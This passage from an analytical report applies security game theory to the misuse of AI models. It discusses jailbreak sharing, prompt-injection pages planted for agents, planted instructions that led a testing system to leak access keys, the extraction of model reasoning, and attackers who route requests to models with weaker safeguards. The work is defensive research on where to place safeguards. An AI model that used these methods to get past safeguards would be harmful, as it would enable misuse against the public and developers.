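Publishing weights comes closest to the commitment in Stackelberg's own example. The developer can release a better protected model later, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it. Attackers can therefore choose the most useful model ever published, so the best model available to them never gets worse. The commitment also has to hold against future attackers, who may have better tools than those the developer tested against. The developer mostly commits to the model's abilities, since people can remove the safeguards by editing published weights. Members of criminal forums already do so, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

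With a hosted model, the defender and the attacker keep responding to each other. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions under new names. A repeated game describes this better than a single commitment does. Kim and colleagues cite an early example, *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015) by Maria-Florina Balcan and others, in which the defender learns as attacks arrive.

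The freedom to move again can also hurt the defender, because deterrence depends on commitment. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, a defender who paid 2 per unit of discovery spent 6 to raise its discovery rate from 1 to 4, and the attacker stopped searching. The defender is then testing for weaknesses that no attacker is seeking, so a developer that could change its mind would cut the extra testing. The attacker can foresee the cut and keep searching. If neither side can commit, the equilibrium has a discovery rate of about 2.04, the attacker wins the race 29 percent of the time, and the defender's total cost is 7.80 instead of 6. A long contract with outside testers, or a reputation for never cutting the budget, would remove some of that added cost.

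With an agent, the order of moves can even reverse. An attacker may plant a page that stays unchanged until the agent reads it. If the developer changes the safeguards before then, the attacker has committed first, without seeing the defense the page will face. An attacker who can watch what the agent does and rewrite the page moves second again.

### What the attacker can see

Someone who has the weights can examine the whole model and test attacks on it in private. An attacker targeting a hosted model has to learn by sending requests, and each one may alert the developer. One company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning still sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked.

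Attackers also compare defenders, much as a Stackelberg follower compares targets. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to collect answers about computer security from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train its own model. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another company's model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply.

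Other attackers do not know which defender they face. One criminal group sold cheap access to Claude and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Someone who writes a hostile web page may not know which agents will read it. The models of noisy observation from earlier in this report already allow for such mistakes, so measuring the noise is more useful here than new theory. The noise is small for an attacker who has the model's weights and large for one who buys access through a reseller.

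An attacker who cannot see the agent may still get a clear signal when an attack works. In another of Anthropic's cases, an attacker planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing system hand over its access keys, which let software use a model at the owner's expense. The attacker then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days.

### What attackers want, and whether they know they got it

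To predict the attacker's choice, the defender needs to know what the attacker wants. People who misuse language models include spies, thieves, activists and paid propagandists, and some of them gain from harm that never happened. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators had asked the company's models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to inflate how well the campaigns had worked.

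An operator whose employer pays for apparent results can profit from propaganda that persuades nobody. The operator's gain is then not the public's loss, so the game is not zero-sum, and a defender who infers the harm from the attacker's effort will overestimate it. A defender could instead underestimate the harm in Anthropic's biology cases. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but what they learned could still help someone who did.

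The Bayesian game can represent all these types, but the data needed to estimate their payoffs and their shares of the population are missing. In a separate study, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that an attacker's technical sophistication is a poor guide to the risk they pose. A defender therefore cannot easily infer an attacker's type from their technique. The study also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and their mix of types may differ from that of all attackers.

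Attackers differ as much in how well they can recognize success as in what they want. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products had detected its tools, so it got an answer quickly. People running an influence campaign may never know clearly whether it worked. Buyers of criminal software also have trouble telling whether it works. One seller claimed that its hacking tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the forums, could not verify the number.

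This matters for defenses that rely on false answers, like the decoy Wu and colleagues propose. Their game could easily include a delay and a chance of error in the attacker's learning, but someone would have to measure both for each field.

### Targets that nobody listed

Anthropic sorts the misuse it finds into seven areas, such as cyber operations, fraud and biology. A security game with seven targets would be easy to solve, but the targets within each area are harder to list. Anthropic designed its biological classifier, a filter that recognizes dangerous requests, to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic power. Two of the researchers in the company's report were working on new toxins, with medical uses as the main stated purpose, and the classifier let most of the work through, as intended. In the game's terms, the defender had left this target off its list, so the target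 had almost no coverage.

Better optimization cannot correct this kind of omission. Majumdar and Chavan's model of a growing list is more realistic, but it guarantees that the defender eventually stops an attack only if testers have a lasting chance of finding it. That chance may be zero when testers never look at a whole category. The developer then needs information from outside its own tests, such as the account investigations through which Anthropic found these cases.

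An agent is easier to describe as a list of targets. An attacker can phrase planted instructions in endless ways, but they can only cause actions the agent can take, such as reading a folder, sending a message or making a payment. The company running the agent can list these actions, remove the ones it does not need and require a person to approve the most dangerous. Help Net Security similarly advises keeping coding agents away from sensitive folders and having a person approve their commands. Human attention is then the scarce resource, and the game with guards and targets applies almost unchanged. This still leaves actions, such as sending an e-mail, that can be harmless or harmful depending on their content.

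### Many attackers who share discoveries

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One account in Anthropic's report was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, while Anthropic attributes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one Chinese company, Alibaba. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of its accounts also carried requests from two other developers. Anthropic now tries to trace such networks to an organization and act against all of that organization's accounts at once.

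Several attackers need not change the defender's best strategy. A filter, unlike a guard, can stop one attacker and still be available to stop others. If the game is zero-sum and the attackers act separately, the coverage that minimizes the loss from one of them also minimizes the total loss. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Jiarui Gan, Edith Elkind and Michael Wooldridge that extends security games to several uncoordinated attackers.

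Sharing discoveries makes no difference in the standard game, where every follower already knows its best response, but it matters when attackers have to search. Suppose that 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a jailbreak in a given week. If they keep their finds to themselves, one person on average has a working jailbreak. If they share them immediately, there is a 63 percent chance that all 100 have one, for an average of 63 people.

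Sharing a jailbreak also alerts the developer to it. Suppose the developer takes 30 days to notice and close a jailbreak that one person uses quietly, but only two days to close one it reads about. For each week of searching, attackers then get an average of 30 person-days of use if they keep their finds private and 127 if they share them. The developer would have to close a shared jailbreak within about half a day to make sharing worse for the group than keeping finds private. The example leaves out that some people would stop searching and wait for others to post.

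The inputs to such a calculation are scarce. Bitsight counted posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that talk of jailbreaking grew by roughly three-quarters, but this doesn't measure attacks. The count also misses closed channels, and moves to them probably explain some of the 49 percent fall in talk of ransomware over the same months. Anthropic provides stronger evidence of sharing. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026 it had seen every kind of attacker it investigated work this way, and anyone could download software that did much of the same.

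### Harm that builds up over many answers

Most of the games in this report assign a payoff to one attack on one target. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. Briefings to the manager's director described the work as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that the requests seemed "individually mundane", which makes such activity hard to identify.

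Attackers can also divide the work among models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages from more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, a second company's model to suggest replies for hired staff, and another model to make pictures. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed how the apps deceived their users or made money from them.

Suppose a harmful project takes six harmless-looking steps, and a reviewer would recognize it after seeing any three. If three developers each see two steps, none of them recognizes the project, although their combined logs would be enough. Anthropic shared what it learned about the dating apps with the other developers, but only after it had found the operation itself. Combining logs routinely would expose the conversations of honest customers. Some services keep no logs for privacy reasons, and the platform that served the virologists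 used one of these services to hide its content.

No extension of the Stackelberg model yet handles an attacker's project well when the defender sees only part of it. Han and Zhu's game follows a single conversation, but a defender with a partial view would need a game that covers several conversations and includes hidden moves. The payoffs would also have to assign a value to partial progress, and the data needed to estimate how much each step contributed are missing.

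Counting answers can also overstate the harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Wu and colleagues' game gives the attacker a full point whenever a request gets past the filter, so it would score this case as a long series of complete successes for the attacker. But Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher on the company's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, its much stronger model Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A useful payoff should measure what the attacker gained over working without the model. Anthropic tries to do this for cyberattacks by estimating the gain in speed, scale and depth.

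### The same request from different people

That grant application proposed to find viral genes that disable the immune response and to show that deleting one of them weakens the virus. The same findings could help someone make a safer virus or a more dangerous one. The classifier did not block the work because the stated aim was a weaker virus. A filter based only on the text has to treat a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher alike if they ask the same question.

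Suppose a developer receives 10,000 such requests, all worded alike, and ten come from people with harmful plans. The developer loses 1 for each legitimate request it refuses and *H* for each harmful one it answers. It can also check who its users are. Suppose 9,000 of the 9,990 legitimate requests and one of the ten harmful ones come from people who pass the check.

| Policy | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Loss, *H* = 50 | Loss, *H* = 2,000 | Loss, *H* = 20,000 |
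|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 | 500 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Answer approved users only | 990 | 1 | 1,040 | 2,990 | 20,990 |

Answering only approved users is the best of the three policies when *H* is between 110 and 9,000. Below 110, the checks turn away too many honest people. Above 9,000, a single harmful user who passes the checks does more damage than refusing everyone would.

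Developers are moving toward such tiers. Anthropic launched its recent models, most notably Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions with both good and bad uses. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programs, combined with checks on accounts and institutions and stored data for finding misuse later. Its own classifier's failure to separate good uses from bad supports this argument, but the company is judging its own products.

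In game theory this is a signaling problem. One player knows something about itself that the other does not, such as its purpose, and takes a visible action that may reveal it. A signal is informative only if honest users can send it more easily than attackers can. Stolen access keys undermine the signal because the attacker's requests appear to come from the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic reports that one activist's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month, its traffic mixed with the owners' own. If stolen credentials let through five of the ten harmful requests in the example, approving users at an *H* of 2,000 would lose 10,990, slightly more than refusing everyone.

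A person's true identity can also be a poor guide to their purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. People inside the tier also become targets. One attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, including attacks on AI vendors, and all of them failed.

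The defender can choose who plays only if it hosts the model, because publishing the weights gives everyone the same access. Checking the user does not help when an agent reads hostile text written by someone else. The company running the agent would instead have to decide which sources of text to trust.

Data on how refusals affect honest users are hard to collect. An honest user who is refused may simply leave, and the developer's log then looks the same as it would after stopping an attacker. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so even a suspicious-looking group can contain mainly harmless work. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news article, describes one disputed case, which cannot show how common such cases are. A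 security researcher who had written about taking control of a television to see what data it collected lost a ChatGPT account for "cyber abuse". The researcher denied using OpenAI's models to look for or exploit weaknesses, and as of October 28 OpenAI had not confirmed what led to the ban.

### Attackers who can go elsewhere

In the standard game, the follower can only attack the leader or do nothing, but a real attacker can use another system, which economists call an outside option. Suppose help from a hosted model is worth 10 to an attacker and help from a published model with no safeguards is worth 6. The hosted model's safeguards stop a share *c* of attacks. Some attackers settle on one system, as Zhipu did after its trouble with Fable. Others try the hosted model first and fall back on the published one. The platform that served the virologists did this automatically, sending a competitor's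 more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

| Share of attacks stopped, *c* | Payoff to an attacker who picks one system | Payoff to an attacker who falls back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

An attacker who picks one system leaves the hosted model once *c* passes 0.4, and further protection only adds refusals for honest users. An attacker who can turn to another system after failing keeps trying the hosted model, so protection helps until *c* reaches 1. If each failed attempt also lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, for example because it loses an account, it stops trying when *c* reaches 0.8. The attacker always gets at least 6. A developer that counts only misuse of its own model would see the problem disappear, while the public would still face more than half of the original harm.

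The outside option adds one number to the game, the value to the attacker of the best published model, but that value changes over time. If it rose from 6 to 9, perfect safeguards on the hosted model would reduce the attacker's payoff only from 10 to 9. Bitsight found that discussion of published models such as Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models rose sharply on criminal forums, as skilled members moved to systems where no company checks requests or bans accounts. Access is also cheap. One reseller offered GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service.

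Hosted models may themselves improve an attacker's outside option. Anthropic says that Zhipu trained its GLM models partly on reasoning it had extracted from Claude, and that safeguards do not carry over when another developer copies a model's abilities this way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims about its competitors. If they are right, a hosted developer that fails to stop such copying improves the outside option of every attacker it later turns away.

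Safeguards on a hosted model can prevent the extra harm an attacker could do with it compared with their outside option, a model they can download. They are therefore still worth having when the hosted model is far ahead, and they belong where the gap between the two models is large. An old hosted model that adds little to what people can download needs less protection against the same request than a new one does. Measuring the gap requires testing both models on the same harmful tasks, with the downloadable model's safeguards removed.

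### The worst case as a safety margin

Modelers can answer many of these points by saying they deliberately assumed an unrealistically strong attacker. Kim and colleagues make this argument about the attacker's knowledge of the policy. Wu and colleagues defend both their perfectly informed attacker and their fixed payoff as a safety margin, citing similar practice in the design of other robust systems. The evidence on sharing supports this defense, because when discoveries and software spread, ordinary attackers can soon do what only the best could do before.

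The objection is that a margin against one attacker can leave the defender exposed to others. Suppose that a developer can stop one of two kinds of attack completely or divide its effort between them. A successful attack of the first kind does 100 units of harm and takes expert skill, while one of the second kind does 30, and anyone can attempt it. Against an expert who picks whichever kind has the higher expected harm, the best plan puts 77 percent of the effort on the first kind and the rest on the second, which limits expected harm to about 23 units per attack. If only 1 percent of attackers are experts who choose the first kind and the rest attempt the second, expected harm under this plan is still about 23 units per attack, compared with 1 unit if all the effort went to the second kind.

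Wu and colleagues' formula can mislead in a similar way. A developer who took its pessimistic predictions for larger budgets literally might see little point in paying for filters, although filters still stop many people who copy a known jailbreak. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary, and they suggest working out what the games can guarantee against weaker, more realistic ones.

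The value of the margin depends on the share of experts and the size of the worst loss. In the example, the developer should protect against the first kind of harm only if more than 23 percent of attackers can carry it out and choose to. That share is probably growing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI, and a year later the company had seen lone operators run campaigns against many victims that until recently would have taken a skilled team. The size of the loss matters even more. If the first kind of harm caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.3 percent, or about one attacker in 300.
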